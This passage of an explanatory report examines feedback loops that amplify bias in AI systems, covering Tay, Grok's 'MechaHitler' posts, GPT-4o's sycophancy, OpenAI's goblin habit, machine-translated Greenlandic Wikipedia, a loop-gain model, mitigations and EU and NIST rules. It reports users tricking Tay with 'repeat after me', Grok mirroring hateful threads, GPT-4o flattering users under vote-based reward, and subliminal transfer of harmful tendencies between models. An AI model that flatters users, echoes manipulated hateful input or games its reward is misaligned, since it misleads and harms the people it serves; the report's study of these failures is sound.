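| Greenlandic Wikipedia | Not seen | Seen as far as publication | Not measured | Not seen |

### Tay and Grok

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe in March 2016. According to CNN (2016), the bot picked up new language from the people who talked to it, and in less than a day it was praising Hitler and wishing death on feminists. Some users had found that Tay would repeat anything they told it to after the words "repeat after me", and others tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Microsoft called this a coordinated attack.

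Tay is weaker evidence for a feedback loop than it looks, because it could repeat a sentence on request without learning anything. PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay also added the phrases to its vocabulary, but Microsoft's Peter Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Even if Tay did learn the phrases, it learned them from users. In a feedback loop, Tay's own posts would have made its later posts worse, which neither report describes. There is also no sign that distrust played a part, since the users responsible were trying to get abusive answers.

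On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that deprecated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI said the fault was separate from the underlying language model.

Grok's account posted a longer explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. xAI had tested Grok's hidden instructions to find which lines caused the behaviour. One was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and another was to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. As a result, Grok followed the earlier posts in a thread even when they were hateful, and reinforced any leanings users had introduced.

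The hateful posts thus affected Grok's answers because it read them just before replying, without any change to the model. The effect could build up within a thread, since Grok might also follow its own earlier replies. This is an inference, though, because the explanation mentions only leanings that users had triggered.

Within about a week, one of Grok's toxic outputs spread to the web and returned in its answers without any retraining. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself MechaHitler. xAI described this in a statement that appears in a second post by Willison (2025).

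This is a real but narrow loop for toxic output. It depended on an unusual question, and xAI did not say how many people received such an answer. The company responded by adding instructions for Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of "past Grok", Elon Musk or xAI.

User complaints appear to have helped counter the problem. According to a post from Grok's account, quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025), X's millions of users allowed xAI to quickly find where training could be improved. The company was commenting during a scandal, and it released no figures on complaints or users leaving. Still, its comment conflicts with the idea that offended users stop giving feedback, at least when the offence is public and obvious.

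### Flattery and goblins at OpenAI

The GPT-4o case is the clearest evidence that ordinary users' ratings can make a deployed model worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers. The model then writes new answers, which OpenAI scores with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT.

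The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes that users' votes combined with several other changes to weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

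OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It completed the release on Friday 25 April and changed the hidden instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the old version, partly because of user feedback.

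In Torkestani and Mansouri's account, models get worse because dissatisfied users stop giving feedback, but GPT-4o got worse partly because OpenAI gave more weight to feedback from satisfied users. Bias could get worse in the same way, since a model that agrees with everything will also agree with a user's prejudices. But OpenAI did not report any effect on social bias or say how much of the model's flattery came from this feedback. It withdrew the update within days, so the case covers only one round of the cycle.

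ChatGPT mentioned goblins unusually often for several releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Such mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

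The reward signal for the Nerdy personality was responsible for the mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems and found that in 76.2% of its datasets this signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned either creature. As mentions increased in Nerdy answers, the habit also spread to answers written without that personality, where mentions increased by nearly the same proportion.

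OpenAI then describes a feedback loop in post-training:

1. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
3. Some of these answers become written examples for fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning makes the model still more likely to mention goblins.

A search of the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also unusually common, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality.

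Of these cases, this one comes closest to the data half of the proposed loop. A model's outputs became training data, and the next release showed more of the same habit. But we can't infer the loop gain from it, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may have continued to push the model towards goblins. OpenAI did not report training a second version without the goblin examples, which would have separated the effect of the reward from the effect of reusing outputs.

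A stereotype could spread in the same way if a reward signal happened to favour it. It would probably last longer, because a salary recommendation that is slightly too low is harder to notice than a goblin in an answer about software.

### Machine translation in a small language

Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to its Wikipedia in two decades. In September 2025 a Wikimedia committee accepted a proposal to close the site, for reasons given in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025). Most articles were short or unintelligible. They often contained nonsense produced by experimental translation software and, later, tools such as Google Translate, and a single administrator had to find and delete it.

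Bad translation counts as bias if a system serves speakers of one language much worse than speakers of another, even when no sentence is offensive. The Greenlandic case shows how such a bias could reinforce itself. When few people write in a language online, a handful of enthusiasts with a translation tool can produce much of the available text. A developer who trains on that text would get a worse translator, which would produce worse articles.

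The committee's decision documents only the first part of the loop, in which machine text enters a public source. It does not identify a model that became worse after training on the articles. The committee also mentions a seemingly negative attitude in Greenland toward the project but gives no cause, so this is not evidence that machine translation caused a loss of trust.

Machine-translated text can also make its own effects harder to detect. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) describes a test with Flores, a set of Wikipedia sentences in many languages used to evaluate translation. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini retranslate the English sentences, then used its translations as the reference for scoring three families of translation models. Most scores were higher than with the original translations, and the ranking of the models could change. If machine-translated text enters both the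 training data and the test, a translation model may therefore appear to improve while it gets worse.

### An estimate for the web route

Published descriptions of the wider loop tend to describe its structure without estimating its strength. Kasneci and Kasneci draw a cycle in which synthetic content degrades the information people need to oversee AI, but they call the diagram schematic and say it illustrates hypotheses, not empirical estimates. Kolt and colleagues give no rate at which biases might compound. The calculation below is also only illustrative, and it covers only the route through published text.

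Let *h* be the average bias in human text, *s* the share of model text in the training data, and *a* the ratio of bias in a model's outputs to bias in its training data. This time *b* stands for the bias in the current training data, which changes from one generation to the next. Then

bias in the next training set = (1 − *s*)*h* + *s* × *a* × *b*.

Human text contributes (1 − *s*)*h* each time, and the loop gain is *s* × *a*. If the gain is below 1, the bias settles at

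(1 − *s*)*h* / (1 − *s* × *a*).

Suppose that 24% of the training data is model text, the same as its estimated share of web pages, and that models produce text 50% more biased than the data they were trained on, so *a* is 1.5. The gain is then 0.36. Bias in the training data rises to 12% above the human level after one generation, 16% after two and 18% after three, and levels off at 19%. Most of the rise comes in the first round, as it did on average in the five-round experiment with biographies.

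The table shows where the bias settles, relative to human text, for other values.

| Model text in training data | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1.2 | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3% | +1% | +3% | +6% |
| 10% | −5% | +2% | +6% | +13% |
| 24% | −14% | +7% | +19% | +46% |
| 50% | −33% | +25% | +100% | No limit |

If *a* is exactly 1, the loop changes nothing because model text is as biased as its training data, while if *a* is below 1, each generation dilutes the bias in human text. With 24% model text, bias would grow without limit only if models more than quadrupled the bias in their data. If *a* were 1.5, model text would have to make up at least two thirds of the data for bias to grow without limit.

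The bottom row is plausible. If AI text's share of web pages kept growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, it would reach half in a little over three years. The risk would then be higher, and so would the uncertainty, because the result is much more sensitive to *a* at that share.

A model's own exaggeration can add more bias than the feedback loop does. When *a* is 1.5, a model trained only on human text produces outputs 50% more biased than that text. With 24% model text in the training data, the loop eventually raises that excess to 78%. Someone who saw only the later model might attribute all of it to the loop, although most of it would be there without any recycled data.

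### From web pages to training text

The value of 24% for *s* is convenient but probably wrong for any particular model. It is a share of pages, including pages that people wrote and a model edited, while developers measure training data in tokens. Developers also filter the data and mix in older pages, code and reference works, which changes the share further.

Suppose that 70% of a training set is web text and that half of this web text dates from before ChatGPT. If 24% of the rest is AI text, the share of model text in the whole set is

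0.70 × 0.50 × 0.24 = 8.4%.

With *a* at 1.5, bias would settle about 5% above the human level instead of 19%. The first two shares are invented, but they show how quickly the estimate falls when a developer mixes sources. Popular accounts often leave out these steps. For example, The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) calls the AI text that Pew found on new web pages "exactly the diet" that can make the next generation of models worse.

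The web share can also be too low, because it leaves out synthetic data that developers make on purpose. In its account of the flattering update, OpenAI says it fine-tunes models on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". Such examples are a tiny part of a model's training text but strongly influence its answers, so counting tokens would understate their effect, as the goblin case shows.

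### How much do models exaggerate bias?

The ratio *a* is even harder to estimate. Three of the experiments described earlier measured the same quantity in both human data and the first model's outputs, and they give very different values for *a*.

| What the researchers measured | Human data | First model | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Woman" labels for activities such as cooking, above an even split | 20 points | About 40 points | About 2 |
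| Faces judged "more sad", above an even split | 3.1 points | 15.3 points | 4.9 |
| Toxic sentence completions | 23% | 14.5% | 0.63 |

An *a* of 4.9 would give a gain above 1 with only 24% model text, but that classifier learned from inconsistent human answers. With accurate labels and a similar tilt, Glickman and Sharot's results give an *a* of about 1. The ratio depends on the data quality and the task, and none of these three systems resembles a current chatbot.

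The value of *a* also depends on what counts as zero bias. If researchers measured the photograph labels from 0% instead of an even split, the human share of 70% and the model's 90% would give an *a* of about 1.3, not 2. The equation also fails when a bias is already close to its maximum. With an *a* of 2 and 24% model text, it then predicts that about 108% of the labels would eventually be "woman".

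Post-training may push *a* below 1, especially for the overt prejudice that raters recognise. It seems to reduce covert bias less, so *a* could be below 1 for insults and above 1 for stereotypes that depend on a name or a dialect. Recycled text would then make the web more polite while strengthening the associations that are hardest to see. Tests of finished models are consistent with this, but they did not measure the bias in the training data, so they cannot be used to estimate *a*.

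A single ratio can also mislead because the gain depends on how much the outputs change when the data change, which the ratio doesn't measure. In the experiment with text from 4chan, adding toxic data made the outputs less toxic after preference training. The outputs were still somewhat toxic, so *a* was positive even though the effect of adding toxic data was negative. If a model were trained to refuse every request for a racist joke, the number of such jokes in its data might not affect its outputs at all.

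### If people adopt the bias

The equation treats *h* as fixed, but human text may absorb some of the models' bias. If we again assume that it moves a tenth of the way from its original bias towards the outputs' bias, 24% model text has the same influence as about 32% would if human text didn't change. With *a* at 1.5, bias then settles 30% above the original human level instead of 19%. With *a* at 0.5, the absorption lowers bias further, to 19% below that level instead of 14%.

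This assumes that people return to their original views before each new generation of models influences them. If their views changed permanently, human bias would no longer stay at a fixed level that limits the loop. Each generation, people would move a tenth of the way towards the outputs, which would make the next outputs more biased. With the same values, bias would eventually grow by about 7% per generation until it approached a ceiling, even though the gain from model text alone is only 0.36.

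People are unlikely to adopt bias permanently on this scale, because they also learn from their friends, their work and older books. Still, the calculation shows why it matters whether the bias they adopt fades.

### The route through trust

A similar estimate for the trust route would need at least four numbers: how much trust falls when outputs become more biased, how many users then leave or stop rating answers, how their feedback differs from everyone else's, and how much the resulting change in feedback affects the next model.

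Only the first number has anything like a measured value, and in the experiment with all-male pictures the average fall was too small to distinguish from chance. The survey on emotional support linked perceived bias to less use through lower trust, but only weakly. The GPT-4o update shows that the last number is not always zero. But OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave to users' votes, and those votes expressed approval.

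Trust may even rise while a system remains biased. Kasneci and Kasneci describe "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance its performance justifies. Repeated satisfactory answers increase reliance, while serious failures may be too rare to reduce it. They offer this as a framework rather than a measured effect. If it is right, most users of a subtly biased chatbot will keep supplying ratings, and the main danger is that they will approve of biased answers.

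The missing measurements fall into two groups. The first three rows of the table concern the web route, and the others concern trust.

| Quantity | Closest evidence | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of model text in training data | Surveys of web pages | The share of tokens left after filtering, for a named model |
| Ratio of output bias to data bias | Small models and classifiers | The same bias in a large model's data and in the outputs people publish |
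| Adoption by writers | Experiments in a single session | People's unassisted writing months later |
| How often users notice bias | Studies that asked people to look for problems | The rate in everyday use, by group |
| Departures because of bias | Stated intentions and simulations | Retention by group after a change that affects only some groups |
| Feedback lost through departures | Simulations | How leavers rated answers before they left, compared with those who stayed |
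| Effect of lost feedback on the next model | The GPT-4o update, for added feedback | Two otherwise identical models, one trained without the leavers' ratings |

Developers already hold much of this information, but they would need a lawful and reliable way to compare groups of users.

Even a small effect through trust could change the total considerably. With 24% model text and an *a* of 1.5, the web route alone leaves bias 19% above the human level. If the trust route added 0.1 to the gain, the figure would be 41%. If distrust lowered the gain by 0.1, because people used the system less and copied less from it, the figure would be 3%. The available evidence does not show whether trust raises or lowers the gain, or whether its effect is close to that large.

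## What weakens the loop, and at what cost?

Developers can try to weaken each link of the loop by filtering training data, keeping model outputs out of it, changing how they train models, and helping users notice and report bias. Most of these measures have some effect, but several can remove text written by the groups that bias already disadvantages.

### Toxicity filters

The crudest filter is a blocklist, which discards any page that contains a listed word. The makers of C4, the web collection in Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan text, used one. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in English that a dialect classifier associated with Hispanic writers, compared with 6.2% for English associated with white writers. The list was also especially likely to remove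 pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, including many that were neither offensive nor sexual.

At these rates, the amount of African American English falls by about 38% relative to white-aligned English (0.58 / 0.938 ≈ 0.62). A model trained on the remaining text has fewer examples of the dialect and will probably handle it worse. If developers use the same list before every pretraining run, the loss recurs in each generation and adds to the constant source *b* in the simple formula for the loop. A filter that reduces insults can therefore increase bias in the quality of service.

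Classifiers that score whole passages are more selective, but they can make similar mistakes. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2. The methods worsened the model's predictions of African American English and text mentioning minority groups more than its predictions of white-aligned English. The toxicity data behind these methods linked the dialect and group names with abuse, so the methods suppressed harmless uses too.

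The problem has continued since those early models. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they described. The filters reduced harmful content but made vulnerable groups more underrepresented in the data. Li and colleagues found that removing toxic text can also make a model harder to detoxify later.

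Before using a filter, a developer can compare how often it removes harmless text in different dialects or about different groups. This costs little, but people who know the dialects need to judge which text is harmless.

### Traits that filters cannot see

Even a perfect content filter would miss some of what one model passes to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. In a similar test, a model fine-tuned on numbers from a model with harmful tendencies acquired those tendencies too.

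The effect generally disappeared when the two models did not share a base model. Models that start from the same parameters respond to training in similar ways, so training one to imitate another's output can shift it towards the other's behaviour, even when the output is about an unrelated subject.

A stereotype might spread the same way when a developer uses one model's outputs to train a close relative, though Cloud and colleagues did not test social bias. Web text is a less likely route because it mixes the outputs of many unrelated models with human writing. A developer could generate synthetic data with a model built on a different base, at the risk of importing that model's visible biases. For both web text and synthetic data, it helps to know which model wrote a text, but developers may not be able to tell from the text alone.

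### Labels, watermarks and detectors

A provenance label records where a text or picture came from, for example in the file's metadata. Labels are easy to lose, because copying a paragraph or taking a screenshot leaves them behind.

A watermark is part of the output itself. In the method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), the software divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before it writes each one. The division looks random but depends on the preceding text and can be reproduced later. The software makes green tokens slightly more likely, and a detector counts them. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, the test score for a passage of *T* tokens is

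*z* = (green tokens − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4).

Watermarks are hard to detect reliably in short posts. A 200-token passage with 130 green tokens has a *z* of 4.2, which human text would reach by chance less than once in 50,000 passages. A 20-token passage with 13 green tokens has the same proportion, but about one in eight human passages of that length would have at least as many. Paraphrasing also makes watermarks harder to detect, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch them off.

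Developers have to rely on detectors such as Pangram to identify synthetic text that has no watermark. Wang, Niu and Li think filtering out synthetic content is unlikely to be practical, because nobody can identify it reliably. But a filter that misses many pages can still weaken the loop considerably.

The table applies the earlier equation for the web route, assuming that AI text makes up 24% of the pages, models produce text 50% more biased than their training data, and the detector wrongly removes 4.5% of human pages.

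| AI pages removed | AI share afterwards | Long-run bias above human text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 19% |
| 50% | 14% | 9% |
| 72.5% | 8% | 5% |
| 90% | 3% | 2% |

The third row uses the sensitivity that Visokay and colleagues estimated for the open version of Pangram on English text. The same detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of old bilingual pages. If such pages made up 10% of human text, filtering would reduce their share to about 7.7%. A detector can therefore have the same side effect as a toxicity filter. The commercial version of Pangram almost never made this mistake, which suggests that developers can avoid most of this damage with a better detector.

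### Guaranteeing a share of human data

Instead of looking for AI text everywhere, a developer can reserve part of each training set for text that people are known to have written. Fresh human data stabilise training in theory, and the equation for the web route gives an idea of how much is enough. If a developer wants the loop to add no more than a fraction *e* to the human level of bias, the share of model text can be at most

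*s* = *e* / (*a*(1 + *e*) − 1),

where *a* is again the ratio of output bias to data bias, assumed to be above 1. For a limit of 5%, model text can make up 8.7% of the data if *a* is 1.5, but only 4.5% if *a* is 2. A developer who does not know *a* cannot choose the share with confidence.

Text from before ChatGPT is the cheapest source of human writing, but it becomes more outdated every year and contains the prejudices of its time. New writing costs money, and developers have to check that the writers they pay don't use a model. Wyllie and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from archivists, who record where their material came from, and giving more attention and safer working conditions to the people who produce and label data.

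Keeping old data has had mixed results in experiments. When Wang, Cai and colleagues added each round's model-written news articles to all the earlier data, including the original human articles, political slant rose more slowly but did not fall below its starting level. In their task on factual and creative answers, the same method kept bias close to that of models trained on human data. Expiring licences and requests to delete personal data can prevent a developer from keeping all its old data.

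Wang, Niu and Li showed that even a guaranteed share of human data passes on its own bias. Developers therefore also need better sampling or explicit correction.

### Correcting the mix of examples

Wyllie and colleagues tested a correction based on algorithmic reparation, the idea that developers should use models to redress past discrimination as well as to avoid new harm. Their program changes the mix of each training batch, the small set of examples that a model learns from in one step. It usually draws 25% more examples than the batch needs, tries to select equal numbers from every combination of group and label, and fills any remaining places at random.

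With two groups and two labels, a batch of 100 has a quota of 25 for each combination. If the program draws 125 examples to fill the batch, a combination that makes up 10% of the data supplies only about 12 of them, so its share rises to about 12% of the batch. The effect of one batch is small, but the next model learns from the outputs of a model that is slightly more balanced.

In chains of classifiers, resampling reduced unfairness on three of four image datasets. It did not help on FairFace because the generator produced too few usable faces of some racial groups, and resampling can only repeat examples that already exist. The benefit was much smaller when half of the training data were real, partly because the real data had already improved fairness.

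The correction had several drawbacks. In chains of image generators, the most effective version improved fairness on two datasets but reduced accuracy. Repeating the few examples from a small group can also expose them to more labelling errors and more rounds of generation. On the coloured digits, the two groups received the favourable label at more similar rates, but the gap between their error rates grew after generation 15. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters for the task.

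The program also needs a group label for each example. The researchers used a classifier to predict race, age or gender from a picture. For text, a developer would have to guess the writer's identity or dialect, which would introduce further errors and raise privacy concerns.

### Selecting outputs before training

Wang, Cai and colleagues tried to reduce political slant by choosing which outputs the next model learns from. For each prompt, the current model wrote four answers, and a program scored them:

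score = fluency + 3 × similarity.

Fluency scores ranged from 0 to 1. Similarity was +1 if the answer's content was close enough to the human continuation of the same article, and −1 if not. A clumsy but similar answer had a combined score of at least 3, while a perfectly fluent but dissimilar one scored −2. The method also drew more examples from the disadvantaged group.

On the news task, this method reduced bias more than the four alternatives tested, which included keeping old data and simpler ways of choosing among the four answers. On the task about factual and creative answers, it came second to keeping old data. The comparison used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

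Generating four answers for each one kept multiplies the computation needed to produce data. A bigger limitation is that scoring the answers requires a human continuation for every prompt. A developer who had those could train on them directly, so the experiment is more useful as evidence that selection can steer bias than as a practical way to replace human text. Open-ended requests would need a different selection rule, and the researchers warn that a badly designed one could introduce bias.

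The proof by Ferbach and colleagues implies that selection can also make outputs less varied. A developer who selects for fairness would therefore need to check separately that rare topics and dialects remain in the outputs. Ferbach and colleagues proposed no remedy for bias amplification but called it a research priority.

### Training for the worst-served users

Hashimoto and colleagues changed the goal of training, which is usually to minimise the average error. Their method, distributionally robust optimization, minimises the error under the least favourable reweighting of the examples, within a limit. In practice, it can do this by minimising the average of

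(error − threshold)²,

counting only examples whose error is above the threshold. With a threshold of 1, an example with an error of 0.8 counts for nothing, one with an error of 1.5 adds 0.25, and one with an error of 3 adds 4. The model therefore concentrates on the people it serves worst, and the developer does not need to know which group they belong to.

In a simulation with two groups of users, ordinary training usually worked well for both at first, but after about 300 rounds the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly. With the robust method, accuracy stayed at about 80%. In the autocomplete test, median satisfaction among people who typed tweets in African American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and their retention also rose, as described earlier. Satisfaction and retention fell slightly among people who typed in Standard American English.

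Because the method uses no group labels, it may protect the wrong examples. Spam, typing errors and deliberate attacks also produce large errors, and a model could use its capacity to fit them. On web text, gibberish might get more weight than a rare dialect. The researchers consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the worst-served examples may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination. Wyllie and colleagues make a similar objection. A method that uses group labels can target specific groups, but it requires sensitive information about people.

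### Warnings, disclosure and feedback tools

In some of the experiments described earlier, people relied less on a system when warned that it might be biased, mainly if they could check its answers or already wanted to reject them. Only telling people that advice comes from an AI could increase their reliance on it. In Glickman and Sharot's face-judging experiment, participants deferred to the same AI about twice as often when they knew it was an AI as when they thought it was a person.

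Feedback tools could reduce bias without making users more sceptical, by giving developers corrections that would otherwise be lost because users trust the outputs. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 products that ask for such feedback, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant. Common problems were hard-to-find tools, unclear terms and little attention to what users would gain from responding.

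The researchers worked with the online marketplace eBay, where 24 experts each reviewed three products. They then built a prototype and tested it with 13 buyers and sellers. They suggest that good feedback tools could strengthen trust and a sense of control, but they tested usability, not whether people's reliance on the system changed afterwards.

Who gives feedback matters as much as how many people do. Frik and colleagues cite a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries in which average ratings of language models hid the preferences of minority groups. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users but supplies only 4% of the votes. A developer could give each of its votes 2.5 times the weight, but this would amplify the opinions of a few people. It would also work only if the group's members who vote resemble those who don't.

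How developers ask for feedback also matters. They can't tell from a thumbs-down whether an answer was wrong, slow or demeaning. Frik and colleagues describe research in which comments on particular parts of a system were more useful than judgements of the whole output. But longer forms take more effort, so fewer people may complete them. More feedback also won't necessarily reduce bias, since votes helped make GPT-4o more flattering.

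Feedback forms miss biases that users don't notice. To find a gap like the one in salary advice, a developer has to ask the same question many times, changing only the person's gender, as Born and colleagues did. This kind of audit finds only the differences that someone thought to test.

### What the law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops, but only in high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers of these systems must remove the risk of biased outputs affecting the system's later inputs, or keep it as low as they can, and take appropriate measures against any such loops (European Commission, *Article 15*).

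High-risk systems include those for certain uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants, and those covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as some medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the text of Article 15 unchanged. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page, the duty will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

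Article 15(4) does not apply to general-purpose models on their own, which have separate rules under the Act. If a company builds one into a hiring system, the provider of that system must comply with Article 15(4). Under the amended Article 25(4), the model's supplier must agree in writing to give the provider the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not exempt from this requirement.

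The condition that a system must keep learning after release excludes much of the proposed loop. A developer may release a fixed model, then train its successor on web pages that contain the first model's outputs. Neither model learns after its release, so Article 15(4) probably does not apply, even if both are part of high-risk systems. Article 10 partly fills this gap by requiring developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

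Checks before release are not enough for a system that keeps learning. As *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, a model's outputs can change the data it later receives, so its original test data may no longer be representative. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime. User feedback could supply some of this data, but Frik and colleagues found no official standard for collecting it.

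The 2026 amendments may make corrective methods easier to use. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or religion, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the Official Journal, the amendments extend this permission, with the same safeguards, to organisations that deploy such systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. This could help a chatbot's developer compare retention or error rates between groups, but does not require the developer to do so.

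Article 50 of the Act does apply to general-purpose systems. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their outputs in a machine-readable form. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Crawlers could use these marks to exclude AI content from training data, but Article 50 does not require developers to do this.

In the United States, the *Generative AI Profile* (2024) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary but addresses the data half of the loop more directly. It covers 12 risks, including harmful bias and homogenization, and suggests more than 200 actions. One is to assess the proportion of synthetic to other training data and check that the data are not too uniform or too dependent on AI output, though the profile sets no maximum share for synthetic data.
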